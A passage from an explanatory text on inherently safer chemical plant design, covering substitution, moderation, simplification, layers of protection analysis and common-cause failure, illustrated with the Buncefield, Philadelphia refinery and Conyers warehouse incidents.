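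A material that is usually harmless may be the wrong choice in a particular plant. In April 1995 an explosion at a chemical plant in Lodi, New Jersey, killed five workers who were blending a mixture that was unstable in contact with water. The blender used water for cooling and in the seal around its shaft. Murphy and Ackroyd suggest that an inert oil in the seal would have made the process inherently safer.

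Substitution may also leave a hazard where fewer people think to look for it. A public swimming pool can disinfect its water with a solid chlorinating agent instead of chlorine gas from cylinders. The solid is safer to keep beside a pool because it stays where it spills instead of spreading like leaking gas. But a warehouse that supplies many pools may hold an enormous amount of it.

On 29 September 2024, part of a sprinkler system failed at a Bio-Lab warehouse in Conyers, Georgia, and water reached pool chemicals that decompose when wet. The heat set off more sprinklers, which wetted more chemicals. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Chemical Decomposition, Fires, and Toxic Gas Release* (2026), the toxic plume contained chlorine, hydrogen chloride and bromine. About 17,000 people reportedly had to leave the area. Nobody reported an injury, but the warehouse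 was destroyed.

The building held nearly 14 million pounds of pool chemicals. Before construction, the company's contractor had told local officials to expect an average of about 6.2 million pounds of raw materials. The accident shows that a less hazardous material can still be very dangerous in a large enough quantity, so a company that substitutes still has reason to minimize. It does not show that pools should go back to chlorine gas, which suppliers would also have to store in bulk and which can escape without contact with water.

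Safer materials may also require more deliveries. Edwards notes that bleach may be safer to transport than liquefied chlorine but may need more truckloads, so he recommends examining the whole supply chain.

### Moderating

In 1867 Alfred Nobel invented dynamite, which makes nitroglycerine safer to use by absorbing it in an inert solid. This is moderation, since the explosive is the same but its form is less hazardous. Another of Hendershot's examples is handling plastics as pellets instead of fine powder, which can form explosive dust clouds.

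Changing a chemical's form can make a leak much less dangerous. When one company replaced pure ammonia with a 28% solution in water, this cut the distance a hazardous cloud could travel after a leak by a factor of up to ten, depending on the weather and the leak, according to Hendershot. At 21°C, pure ammonia has a vapour pressure of 8.8 atmospheres, so it stays liquid only in a pressure vessel and quickly turns into a large cloud if the vessel breaks. Edwards explains that the pressure of the ammonia over a 19% solution is much less than one atmosphere, so the liquid does not boil when it leaks and the ammonia can only evaporate from the surface.

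EPA works through two spills of hydrochloric acid, a solution of hydrogen chloride gas in water, each from a tank holding 50,000 pounds of 37% acid. In the first, the acid is at ordinary temperature and spills inside a dike, and 107 pounds of gas evaporate each minute. Without the dike the pool would spread further, and the same formula gives about 250 pounds a minute. In the second, the acid is hot, and EPA's simplest method assumes that all 18,500 pounds of gas escape within ten minutes, or 1,850 pounds a minute, as if there were no water. That assumption is deliberately cautious, but it shows that dilution protects much less well once the solution heats up.

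Cold storage is a less secure form of moderation than dilution. Liquid chlorine gives off less vapour when it is colder, so a leak makes a smaller cloud, and Edwards counts cooling as moderation. But the chlorine stays cold only while the refrigeration works, whereas a dilute solution stays dilute during a power cut. At Bhopal, managers had cut back the refrigeration before the accident. If an inherently safe design must stay safe when neglected, dilution qualifies much more easily than cooling.

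Diluted ammonia also needs a bigger tank or more deliveries, because it takes about 3.6 tonnes of 28% solution to supply one tonne of ammonia.

### Concentration and runaway reactions

Dilution can also limit a runaway reaction, and a short calculation shows by how much. The adiabatic temperature rise is the amount by which a mixture would heat up if all the heat of the reaction stayed in it. IChemE's *Technical Process Safety Seminar* describes it as a common measure of how severe a reaction could be. Real reactors come close to this when their cooling fails. The trade magazine Industria Química compares such a reactor to a perfectly insulated flask, because a large vessel has little surface for its volume. The formula is:

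temperature rise = heat of reaction per mole × moles per litre ÷ heat capacity per litre

Suppose a reaction gives off 100 kilojoules (kJ) per mole, and warming a litre of the mixture by 1 °C takes 2 kJ. At 4 moles per litre, the reaction releases 400 kJ in each litre, which can raise the temperature by 200 °C. At 1 mole per litre, it releases 100 kJ, which can raise the temperature by 50 °C.

If the process normally runs at 80°C, the concentrated mixture could reach 280°C after a cooling failure and the dilute one only 130°C. If the product decomposes violently above 200°C, only the concentrated mixture would get hot enough to decompose. According to Industria Química, the heat of the intended reaction would in many cases cause no more than a scare, and the danger comes when that heat sets off side reactions.

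An explosion at T2 Laboratories in Florida in December 2007 followed this pattern. The company was making a petrol additive when it lost control of the intended reaction, and the heat started a second one. In later tests, the second reaction raised the temperature by about 1,300°C a minute and the pressure by about 2,200 bar a minute. The pressure relief device opened too late to help, and the vessel burst within seconds. Four people died. Murphy and Ackroyd argue that less energy would have escaped if the vessel had vented, or even burst, at a lower pressure.

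The concentration in the formula is that of the material still unreacted when the cooling fails, so feeding an ingredient in slowly limits the heating. A batch that will use 4 moles per litre in total, but never holds more than 1 mole per litre unreacted, can heat itself by only about 50 K, as long as the feed stops when the cooling fails. Dilution gives the same limit without anyone having to stop a feed.

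Diluting the reactants requires a larger batch. To react 4,000 moles, a company needs 1,000 litres at the higher concentration and 4,000 litres at the lower one. Both batches release 400,000 kJ, but the larger one spreads the heat through four times as much liquid. Most of the extra 3,000 litres is solvent, which the company has to buy and usually separate from the product afterwards. If the solvent is flammable, it also adds fuel for a fire, so moderating one hazard works against minimizing another.

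Water absorbs heat better than most organic solvents. Its heat capacity is about 4.2 kJ per litre per kelvin, so the concentrated reaction would heat it by only about 95 K, if the chemistry worked in water at all. Another option is a solvent with a low boiling point, which absorbs heat by boiling before the mixture gets too hot. Murphy and Ackroyd note that such a solvent is often more flammable and gives off more vapour.

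Etchells describes a redesign that minimized, substituted and moderated. A company had been making an oxychloride by reacting an oxide with chlorine in six five-tonne reactors, where cooling water could leak in and react violently with the contents. It replaced them with a continuous loop reactor that has less than a hundredth of the inventory. Product already in the loop dilutes the fresh ingredients, so the process needs no extra solvent, and the temperature rises by less than 20°C even though the reaction is fast and gives off heat. The company also changed the chemistry so that it no longer handles chlorine in bulk, and it now cools the outside of the tubes with water sprays at atmospheric pressure, so the water cannot be forced inside.

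Murphy and Ackroyd write that moderating "does not remove the hazard" and only makes harm less frequent or less severe. This is true of ammonia, which is just as toxic when dissolved in water. Diluting a mixture so that its reaction can't heat it to its decomposition temperature does more, because it rules out that route to a runaway. But the material can still decompose if something else heats it, as the waste at Ringwood did when the steam got too hot.

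### Simplifying

Kletz wanted designers to leave out any equipment that a plant does not need, even if it looks harmless. Each extra item can fail or corrode, and it gives people more chances to make a mistake. Workers also have to build and maintain it, and many accidents happen during that work. He suggested, for example, storing non-flammable liquids in translucent plastic tanks, so that operators can see the level and may not need an instrument that could fail.

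One industrial example is a process for making methyl acetate, a solvent. The original plant had a reactor, an extraction column and eight other columns. Hendershot describes how a company replaced all ten with three columns, one of which uses reactive distillation, meaning it carries out the reaction and separates the product at the same time. The change also eliminated the condensers, reboilers, instruments, pipes and flanges that served the old equipment.

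Other simplifications make equipment easier to operate correctly. People are likely to turn the wrong knob on a stove if the knobs are not arranged like the burners. Hendershot once worked in a plant where the control room and the equipment were mismatched in essentially the same way. In another plant, two valves that had to work together were on different floors, so two people had to operate them and could misunderstand each other. Kletz reports that moving one valve next to the other removed that possibility. The idea is much older than its use in the chemical industry. In 1828 the railway engineer Robert Stephenson complained that the controls of steam locomotives were so complicated that they "cannot be managed by 'fools'".

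It is debatable whether simplifying reduces a hazard or only makes errors rarer. Better-placed valves and controls don't change the chemicals, so an accident caused by a mistake is just as bad as before. Removing a pump is a little different, because it removes a place that could leak. Murphy and Ackroyd suggest stacking vessels so that gravity feeds one from another, and Edwards suggests welding pipes that carry highly toxic chemicals instead of joining them with flanges. Other things being equal, a plant with a third as many places to leak should have roughly a third as many leaks, but each leak may be as large as before.

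Simplification can also remove the hazard itself, usually because the same change minimizes, substitutes or moderates. When chemists drop the step that isolates an intermediate, the plant no longer stores or moves that intermediate, which is a form of minimization. The three-column methyl acetate plant may well hold a smaller amount of flammable liquid than the old one. Hendershot gives no inventory figures, but he does show that the new plant has much less equipment that could fail.

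A process with less equipment may be harder to control. Reactive distillation, for example, combines reaction and separation in one unit, so both must run at the same temperature and pressure. This leaves operators a narrower range of safe conditions than separate units would. For this reason Edwards also asks for designs that tolerate errors, such as a vessel strong enough not to collapse if someone accidentally pulls a vacuum on it.

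## How added protective systems work and how they fail

No plant can eliminate every hazard, so engineers must decide how much protection the remaining ones need. For a long time they had no agreed method. According to CCPS's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), project teams argued over how many protections were enough and how strong each had to be, and sometimes settled the matter "by the loudness or persistence of an individual". In the 1990s several companies independently developed a simple calculation to replace these arguments, and CCPS gathered their versions into one book.

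### Multiplying the layers

A layers of protection analysis deals with one accident scenario at a time. The analyst first estimates how often the initiating event happens, meaning the first thing that goes wrong. Each protective layer then gets a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. The accident happens only if the initiating event occurs and every layer fails, so the analyst multiplies:

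accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2 × …

Suppose a reactor loses its cooling about once in ten years, and the vessel will then burst unless something prevents it. An alarm calls an operator, who fails to deal with the problem one time in ten. An automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred, and so does a relief valve.

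| Event | Probability of failure on demand | How often things get this far |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling fails | – | 0.1 per year |
| Operator does not respond to the alarm | 0.1 | 0.01 per year |
| Automatic shutdown fails | 0.01 | 0.0001 per year |
| Relief valve fails and the vessel bursts | 0.01 | 0.000001 per year |

The result is a chance of one in a million per year. A company with a thousand such scenarios across its plants should expect one of these accidents about every thousand years. CCPS calls the method "semiquantitative", and analysts often work in powers of ten because they seldom know the inputs more precisely than that.

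A safeguard counts as a layer only if it could stop the accident by itself, can be checked to confirm that it works, and is independent of the initiating event and the other layers. Independence matters most because the multiplication is wrong without it. For example, if the same power cut stops the cooling and silences the alarm, the alarm gives no protection against that event, and the accident is ten times as likely as the figure in the table.

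International standards grade automatic protective systems by their average probability of failure on demand. The grades are called safety integrity levels.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Reduction in accident frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
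| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The shutdown in the example, at 0.01, is on the border between levels 1 and 2.

### Decay between tests

A relief valve that has stuck shut looks just like a working one until the pressure rises. Engineers find such hidden faults by testing the equipment at intervals. Just after a successful test, the chance that the valve has a hidden fault is close to zero. From then on it grows roughly in proportion to time until the next test, so its average over the whole interval is about half its final value:

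average probability of failure on demand ≈ undetected failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

If a valve develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.02 per year, or once in 50 years, and is tested yearly, the average chance that it is faulty at any given time is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, or 1%. Testing every five years raises the average to 5%, and to nearly 10% just before each test, because faults go unnoticed for longer even though they occur at the same rate.

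Suppose the shutdown and the relief valve in the example both have this failure rate, and the company starts testing them every five years instead of every year. The accident frequency rises from one in a million per year to one in 40,000 per year (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05). If staff test both devices on the same day, the true figure is about a third higher, because the chance of a fault then peaks in both devices at the same time.

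Tests also miss some faults. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) lists several reasons in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*. Testing a canister of explosion-suppressing powder destroys it, for instance, and testing some other parts requires shutting down the plant or exposing staff to pressure or toxic material.

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses illustrative numbers for a shutdown valve that develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.016 per year. The plant stops for a full test only every four years, so the valve's average probability of failure on demand is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, which can reveal faults that make up 0.009 of the 0.016, lowers the average to 0.015. Faults that only the full test can find account for 0.014 of that, so even hourly partial tests would hardly lower it further.

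### Failures that layers share

Companies often install two copies of an important device in case one fails. If each copy fails one time in a hundred, and the failures are independent, both should fail together only one time in 10,000. But a technician may calibrate both copies wrongly, or the same cold night may freeze them. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The usual way to allow for it is to estimate what share of a device's failures would also disable its twin. If the share is 10%:

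probability that both fail ≈ 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

This is about eleven times what it would be if the failures were independent, and nearly all of it comes from failures with a shared cause. A third identical device would hardly help, because it would reduce only the second term.

In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations, together with staff who knew the equipment. They recommended assuming that 11% to 20% of dangerous hidden failures are shared between devices, depending on the equipment, whereas the industry's data handbook gave 5% to 7%. For gas detectors, the figure rose from 7% to 15%. If two detectors each fail one time in a hundred, that increase doubles the chance of losing both, from about 0.0008 to 0.0016.

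Many of the shared failures came from ordinary mistakes in design or upkeep. In one case, 11 valves that should have closed in an emergency were of a type that opens when it fails. In another, six fire dampers on the same air inlet failed a test, then failed again two years later, and no one investigated further. On one installation, none of the emergency valves on the riser pipes would close at low pressure, which is when they would have been needed.

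These percentages are rough. For shutdown valves, the shared part ranged from 5% on one installation to 40% on another. Hauge and colleagues also counted similar valves that failed together in different parts of an installation, so their figures may not match the chance that a device and its backup both fail. For fire dampers, they estimated about 37% from the data but recommended 20% based on their judgment.

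The 10% figure comes only from comparisons of devices of the same type. An alarm and a relief valve have less in common, so 10% may be too high for them, but they may still depend on the same maintenance crew and manager.

### Buncefield, 11 December 2005

HSE and the Environment Agency, the joint authority for Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations, investigated the explosion at Buncefield, a large fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* is the official account of the explosion's causes.

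On the evening of 10 December, petrol began to flow by pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold six million litres. A gauge measured the level and displayed it in the control room. Three alarms, set at successively higher levels, all relied on that gauge. A separate switch, set higher still, should have sounded a final alarm and closed the pipeline valves automatically.

The gauge stuck at 3.05 am. The display showed a steady level while the tank kept filling, so none of the three alarms that the supervisors usually relied on could sound. The switch also failed. By 5.37 am petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and since there was no wind, the vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed it and alerted the staff. At 6.01 am somebody pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firewater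 pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

The explosion injured more than 40 people. The fire spread to more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday and the industrial estate next door was quiet.

The switch on Tank 912 had a lever for testing it. Raising the lever imitated a full tank. Lowering it was useful only on switches installed to detect a low level, and on Tank 912 it disabled the switch. A padlock should have held the lever in its working position, but the manufacturer did not explain this to the installer, whose staff seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering. They left it off, so after a routine test the lever could stay down or drop, leaving the switch disabled. After the accident, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal.

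The gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times since 31 August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it and letting it settle, and sometimes called the contractor, but nobody found the cause. Nobody entered these failures in the electronic defect log, so the operations manager did not know how often they happened. In analyses of similar depots, engineers often assume that such a gauge fails about once in ten years, but this one was sticking at a rate of about 50 times a year. Staff had dealt with it each time until December.

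Other protections failed too. The control room screen showed a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it to the valves, and some supervisors did not know this. The walled enclosures around the tanks, which should have held any spill, leaked at their joints during the fire, and fuel and firefighting chemicals reached the chalk that supplies the area's drinking water. Staff had already seen leaks in one enclosure, but nobody had repaired them.

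The two main protections against overfilling, a gauge and a switch, were separate pieces of equipment, but the same contractor installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same overstretched staff relied on both. The depot was handling four times as much fuel as in its early days. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes 84 hours in a week, and could not see the flow rate in two of the three pipelines. Auditors had checked that safety procedures existed, but not whether anyone followed them. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, five companies had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

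### How companies did the arithmetic afterwards

After the accident, a joint group of regulators and companies recommended layers of protection analysis for fuel depots. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of the analyses that companies then submitted. Many of these companies aimed for a risk to any one person of one in a million per year.

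Many of the analyses did not show that the layers were independent. Two layers often used the same level sensor or controller. In 11 of the 15, both layers against overfilling consisted of an alarm and an operator who had to respond to it, so a distracted operator could make both fail. Analysts usually gave alarm equipment and operators a failure probability of 0.1 each, a number they took from the standard without evidence from their own site.

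One company counted a failure of its tank gauge as an initiating event and then took credit for alarms that depended on the same gauge. It also multiplied its result by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures, so the accident looked ten times rarer. Chambers and colleagues thought neither number belonged in the calculation.

Most analysts also multiplied by the chances that the spilled fuel would ignite and that somebody would be there to be hurt. Excluding one analysis with an apparent misprint, these combined factors ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.07. Some of this variation must reflect real differences between sites, but a spread of more than 150 times makes it hard to have much confidence in a target of one in a million. Only one of the 15 analysts checked how much a doubtful input affected the answer.

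The errors went in both directions. The reviewers thought the company with the double-counted gauge had overestimated how often the gauge would fail. Most of the analysts did recommend better protection.

### The argument for avoiding the hazard

Kletz's case for avoiding hazards rests on three premises:

1. Every protective layer sometimes fails when the plant needs it.
2. Layers decay between tests and share causes of failure, so together they are less reliable than a simple calculation suggests.
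3. An absent hazard can't hurt anyone, so it needs no layer.

He concludes that designers should leave a hazard out, where they can, instead of guarding against it.

Nobody disputes the first premise, since even the highest safety integrity level allows for some failures. The evidence from Norway and Buncefield supports the second, though the size of the effect varies widely. If a company tests often and uses different kinds of equipment for its layers, its real risk may be quite close to the calculated one. The third premise is true almost by definition, but only for the hazard that is absent. The conclusion therefore also requires that the alternative design not introduce another hazard as bad as the first or cost more than the gain in safety is worth.

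The arithmetic also leaves out a point in favour of the argument. Analysts can only calculate the frequency of accidents that somebody has thought of, and none of the 15 analysts described how they made sure they had found every initiating event. Their figures would miss an accident caused by an unknown reaction like the one at Ringwood, but removing the material prevents even that kind.

### Whether enough layers can do as well

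A company can answer that it will keep adding good protective layers until the calculated risk is as low as it would be without the hazard. EPA has also argued that such layers may reduce risk as much as safer technology.

Suppose one plant has a large inventory and the three layers in the worked example, and its worst accident would kill 100 people. A second plant has only the alarm and the automatic shutdown, but its inventory is much smaller, so its worst accident would kill one person. The probability of the worst accident is one in a million per year at the first plant and one in 10,000 at the second, so both average 0.0001 deaths a year. The table shows what each average becomes if the companies neglect their layers.

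| State of the layers | Large inventory, three layers: deaths per year | Small inventory, two layers: deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| As calculated | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Shutdown and relief valve tested every five years instead of yearly | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |
| No layer working | 10 | 0.1 |

The objection is correct as long as the layers stay as good as the analyst assumed. Airlines seem to achieve this, so it is possible. But the calculated risk of the large plant depends on more assumptions, and it rises much faster when they stop being true. If the layers are tested only every five years, the large plant's risk is 25 times its original figure, while the small plant's is five times its original figure. The company also has to pay for the layers for as long as the plant runs, including the time of technical staff who could be doing other work.

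The small plant still relies on its protective layers to keep accidents rare. The calculation can also help designers avoid hazards. CCPS suggests using it early in design to compare alternatives, since a process with a smaller worst accident or fewer initiating events needs fewer layers to reach the same target.

### Whether companies undo inherent measures

Inherent measures don't always last either. A company that has cut its inventory may let it grow again when business is good. The Buncefield depot took over the neighboring terminal's fuel traffic when that terminal closed in 2002, and storage space became so short that supervisors sometimes let tanks fill beyond the higher alarms. The Conyers warehouse also held far more chemicals than the company's contractor had told officials to expect.

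Modifications can also make a safe design unsafe, as the bypass pipe did at Flixborough. From February 1975, a group of managers and engineers at ICI met nearly every week to discuss such cases, and Kletz collected the incidents, some of them serious, in a newsletter. The group gave advice on changes to catalysts, raw materials and operating conditions as well as equipment.

Adding a protective layer modifies a system, so the risk of unforeseen effects counts against this approach as well as against inherently safer design. Hendershot gives the example of early car air bags, which sometimes seriously injured or killed small people, usually women and children, in collisions that would not otherwise have hurt them badly. Manufacturers later made the bags less forceful.

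Undoing an inherent safety measure usually takes a decision, which a careful company can review, whereas a valve can rust shut without anyone deciding anything. The difference isn't absolute, because companies also knowingly run plants with broken protective systems. Staff at Buncefield knew by early April 2004 that a switch on Tank 912 was not working, and the tank stayed in use until they fitted a new one in July.

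The reply does not cover a written limit on a tank's contents, which a single delivery can exceed. Even a smaller tank stays in place only if the company has a procedure for reviewing changes, so inherent measures depend a little on procedural protection.

The case for removing hazards is narrower than "what you don't have, can't leak" might suggest. When two designs do the same job, cost about the same and have the same calculated risk, the one without the hazard is the better choice because its calculated risk depends on fewer things staying true. Its advantage is greatest where the worst accident would be very large and the company can't be sure of maintaining its protective layers for decades. Where the hazard can't be removed, the company still needs those layers.

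## Trade-offs between hazards and attempts to rank designs

Leaving out a hazard makes a design safer only if the replacement is less dangerous. Few replacements are harmless, so engineers usually have to compare one kind of harm with another. They call it risk transfer when a change lowers one risk and raises another, either because a new hazard replaces the old one or because the old hazard moves to other people. The problem is harder when the dangerous property is also the useful one, because nobody can remove it without losing the product.

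### A new hazard in place of the old one

Early refrigerants included ammonia (toxic and flammable), sulphur dioxide (toxic and corrosive) and light hydrocarbons (highly flammable). Hendershot describes how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) replaced them from the 1930s. CFCs do not burn, and breathing small amounts does little immediate harm. Decades later, scientists found that CFCs destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields living things from ultraviolet light, and governments agreed to phase them out.

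Hendershot points out in Chemical Processing that CFCs are still inherently safer than many of their replacements against fire and immediate poisoning. Governments accepted more of those hazards to protect the ozone layer, and engineers then had to reduce them in other ways. Replacing the CFC in a home refrigerator with a light hydrocarbon, without other changes, might require several kilograms, enough to make the air in a kitchen explosive if it leaked. Manufacturers therefore redesigned the whole appliance, and some models now hold as little as 120 grams of isobutane.

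Isobutane can burn only when it makes up at least about 1.8% of the air. If three kilograms leaked into a 30-cubic-metre kitchen and mixed evenly, the gas would make up about 4% of the air, while 120 grams would make up less than 0.2%. Isobutane is heavier than air and could still collect near the floor or inside the cabinet, so the smaller charge greatly reduces the fire hazard but does not eliminate it.

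Supercritical carbon dioxide is another substitute with a hazard of its own. It is compressed until it dissolves things as a liquid does, and it can replace flammable, toxic solvents for extracting substances from a mixture. Hendershot notes that the process needs high temperature and pressure. Carbon dioxide becomes supercritical only above 31°C and about 73 atmospheres, so a company that switches to it replaces a fire hazard with the risk of a vessel bursting.

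Designers who use carbon dioxide as a refrigerant know from the start that it needs high pressure and can build for it. CFCs were in use for about forty years before anyone knew they damaged the ozone layer. Designers can only compare hazards that somebody has recognised, and people have had less time to find the faults of a new material. This is a reason for caution about new substitutes, but too much caution would have kept toxic sulphur dioxide in kitchen refrigerators.

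### The same hazard, moved to other people

A plant that stores less of a hazardous liquid may still use just as much of it each year, so it needs more deliveries. In Chemical Processing, Hendershot describes a plant whose new, smaller tank can't hold the load of a railway tank car, about 300,000 pounds. The plant has to switch to trucks that carry about 30,000 pounds each, so it receives ten times as many deliveries. The risk at the site falls, but the total risk to society may rise.

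Whether transport risk rises depends on the route. A toxic cloud from a truck carrying a tenth of a rail car's load could reach about a tenth of the area, but ten times as many trips roughly cancel that out. The risk stays about the same if a truck is no more likely than a rail car to spill on each trip and as many people live along the road as along the railway. It rises if the road is more dangerous or more people live along it. The National Research Council adds that emergency services in a town with a chemical plant are probably ready for a release, while places along the route are likely to have fewer resources.

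A design may also be safer for a plant's neighbours but more dangerous for its operators. A plant can buy chlorine in 90-ton rail cars or in one-ton cylinders. Cylinders are safer for neighbours several miles away, because a leak from one cylinder probably would not reach them. Operators are safer with the rail car, because they connect and disconnect it once instead of handling 90 cylinders, and each connection might expose them to chlorine. Hendershot thinks both groups are right, since they are worried about different accidents.

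Protective equipment and good procedures can reduce the operators' risk, and a company can train and equip its own staff but not a whole town. It could therefore reasonably choose the cylinders. The plant would then be inherently safer for its neighbours but would rely more on procedural protection than before.

Sometimes a company can avoid the transfer. Hendershot mentions a company that used to ship in ethylene oxide, a toxic and flammable gas, and store it in a large tank. The company built a new plant next to the one that made the gas and brought it in by pipeline, which eliminated both the shipments and the storage. Existing plants can seldom do this.

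### When the dangerous property is the useful one

Petrol has to burn to work as fuel, so nobody can make it inherently safe against fire. Hendershot gives two other examples in Chemical Processing. An airliner is useful because it is fast, but its speed also makes a crash more destructive. Vinyl monomers, the small molecules that link up to form many plastics, are useful because they react readily, but the same reaction can run away and cause an explosion.

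Pesticides are the clearest case, because they are meant to poison something. Aldicarb, which the Institute plant made from methyl isocyanate (MIC), kills worms and sap-sucking insects but is also highly toxic to people. According to the National Research Council, the manufacturer bound it to grains of gypsum, which gave off less dust and so reduced users' exposure. This moderated the hazard, but the company could not substitute something harmless. The remaining option is to make no pesticides at all, which the council says might lead to crop losses, higher food prices and possibly starvation in poor countries.

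This defence is easy to stretch too far. A dangerous property may be necessary in the product but not in everything used to make it. Petrol has to burn, but refineries do not have to make it with an acid that can poison people miles away. A dangerous property may also be necessary for only a few seconds. MIC has to react with other chemicals, but plants do not have to store it in a tank for weeks.

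### Hydrofluoric acid in oil refineries

Alkylate is a high-octane ingredient of petrol, meaning it helps prevent the premature burning known as engine knock. Refineries make it by combining isobutane with propylene or butylene. The reaction needs a strong acid as a catalyst to speed it up. Most refineries use either sulphuric acid or hydrofluoric acid, which the industry adopted in the early 1940s.

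The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fire and Explosions at Philadelphia Energy Solutions Refinery Hydrofluoric Acid Alkylation Unit* (2022) describes the dangers of hydrofluoric acid. The acid boils at about 19°C, so a leak can quickly become a cloud. A concentration of 30 parts per million in air is immediately dangerous to life or health. The acid penetrates the skin and destroys deep tissue and bone, and people have died after contact with as little as 2.5% of their body surface. Inhaling it can cause a fatal build-up of fluid in the lungs.

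The board cites a 2005 study by the U.S. Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, which used the refineries' own worst-case estimates. Seven refineries reported that a release could affect more than a million people, and 28 reported more than 100,000. These figures count everyone within the greatest distance the gas might travel, but a real cloud would blow over only some of them.

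### Philadelphia, 21 June 2019

At 4 am on 21 June 2019, a steel pipe elbow burst in the alkylation unit of the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery. About 117,300 people lived within a mile of the refinery. The pipe carried propane with about 2.5% hydrofluoric acid at some 26 atmospheres. The elbow had worn very thin. It contained more nickel and copper than the pipes next to it, and hydrofluoric acid corrodes such steel faster. Researchers had published figures on this in 2003, but industry standards did not require refineries to inspect every piece of their older pipework.

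The cloud caught fire two minutes later. Within another 31 seconds the control room operator had started a system that drained about 339,000 pounds (154 tonnes) of acid into a separate drum. The operator then tried to start the water cannons, which wash the acid out of the air, but the pumps did not respond. Their control link had failed when the cloud ignited, and the backup power had failed nine seconds later. A worker set out to start the pumps by hand, but the fire made the area too hot to enter. About 40 minutes after the leak began, a supervisor in firefighting gear turned on the pump.

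By then the fire had burst a vessel of liquefied hydrocarbons, and a 38,000-pound piece of it flew across the Schuylkill River. The company estimated that 5,239 pounds of acid escaped and that the water caught a little over a third of it. Five workers and a firefighter had minor injuries, and the board knows of no harm outside the refinery. Property damage was an estimated $750 million. Five days later, the company announced that it would close the refinery.

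The accident offers evidence for both sides of the argument about added protection. The drain system secured about 65 times as much acid as escaped. But the event that made the water cannons necessary also disabled them, a common-cause failure. Luck played a part too, since the drum of acid stood about 200 feet from the vessel that exploded and debris flew as far as 2,100 feet. Federal modellers thought that light winds and the early fire helped keep the acid on the site.

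### Other ways to make alkylate

Sulphuric acid is the main alternative to hydrofluoric acid. It boils at 290°C, so a spill stays on the ground. In 1995 Quest Consultants compared how far a cloud of each acid would travel before it became too thin to threaten the lives of people who breathed it for an hour. The distance for hydrofluoric acid was 2.2 to 5.2 miles in the worst conditions, depending on the mixture and the safeguards, while for sulphuric acid it was never more than about 300 feet.

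Sulphuric acid still burns workers who touch it. The process also uses up much more acid, and many refineries send the spent acid away for regeneration, which adds traffic to roads or railways. But a spill in transit would endanger people nearby, not whole districts, so the added transport risk is small compared with the hazard that the switch to sulphuric acid removes.

Newer catalysts would avoid liquid hydrofluoric and sulphuric acid altogether:

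| Catalyst | What happens in a leak | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrofluoric acid | Forms a toxic cloud that can travel miles | Extreme toxicity |
| Sulphuric acid | Stays mostly liquid | Burns skin, corrodes metal and needs regular replacement |
| Ionic liquid, a salt that is liquid at process temperatures | Gives off almost no vapour | Few refineries have used it for long |
| Solid catalyst, made with a porous mineral | No liquid acid to leak | Much of the public information comes from its developers |

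Chevron tested an ionic liquid for five years in a small unit at its Salt Lake City refinery, then converted the refinery's whole hydrofluoric acid unit to use it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that a second refinery nearby was doing the same, and that several refineries in China use a different ionic liquid, according to that liquid's developer. The board calls these technologies potentially safer but endorses none.

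Changing the catalyst mainly protects the neighbours, because all of these processes still handle large amounts of propane, butane and similar fuels. Some 676,000 pounds of hydrocarbons escaped at Philadelphia, and a sulphuric acid unit could have a fire just as bad. It would therefore be wrong to count the whole $750 million loss as a cost of using hydrofluoric acid, even though corrosion from the acid started the leak.

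EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to loosen its accident rules, puts the cost of modifying or replacing a hydrofluoric acid unit at $50 million to $900 million. The range is wide partly because the estimates cover different jobs. An engineering firm working for a Californian air quality regulator estimated that a new sulphuric acid unit making 25,000 barrels a day would cost about $110 million, and a solid catalyst unit about the same. The refinery at Torrance, California, disputed this, saying that converting its own unit would cost about $900 million. Some companies advertise conversions at 40% to 60% of the price of a new unit, or $44 million to $66 million if a new unit costs $110 million. The refinery had an interest in a high figure and the companies selling conversions had an interest in a low one, so Chevron's actual costs would be better evidence.

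In the same proposal, EPA warns of "risk shifting", arguing that any change to a process can introduce hazards that nobody recognises during the review, especially if the company uses a different chemical or rebuilds much of the plant. CFCs show that this can happen. But protective systems can also bring unexpected hazards, as early air bags did, so the argument alone does not favour keeping the old process. It is weaker still for switching to sulphuric acid, which refineries have used for decades and whose hazards they know. EPA accepts that refineries have successfully adopted potentially safer alternatives to hydrofluoric acid.

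### Methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia

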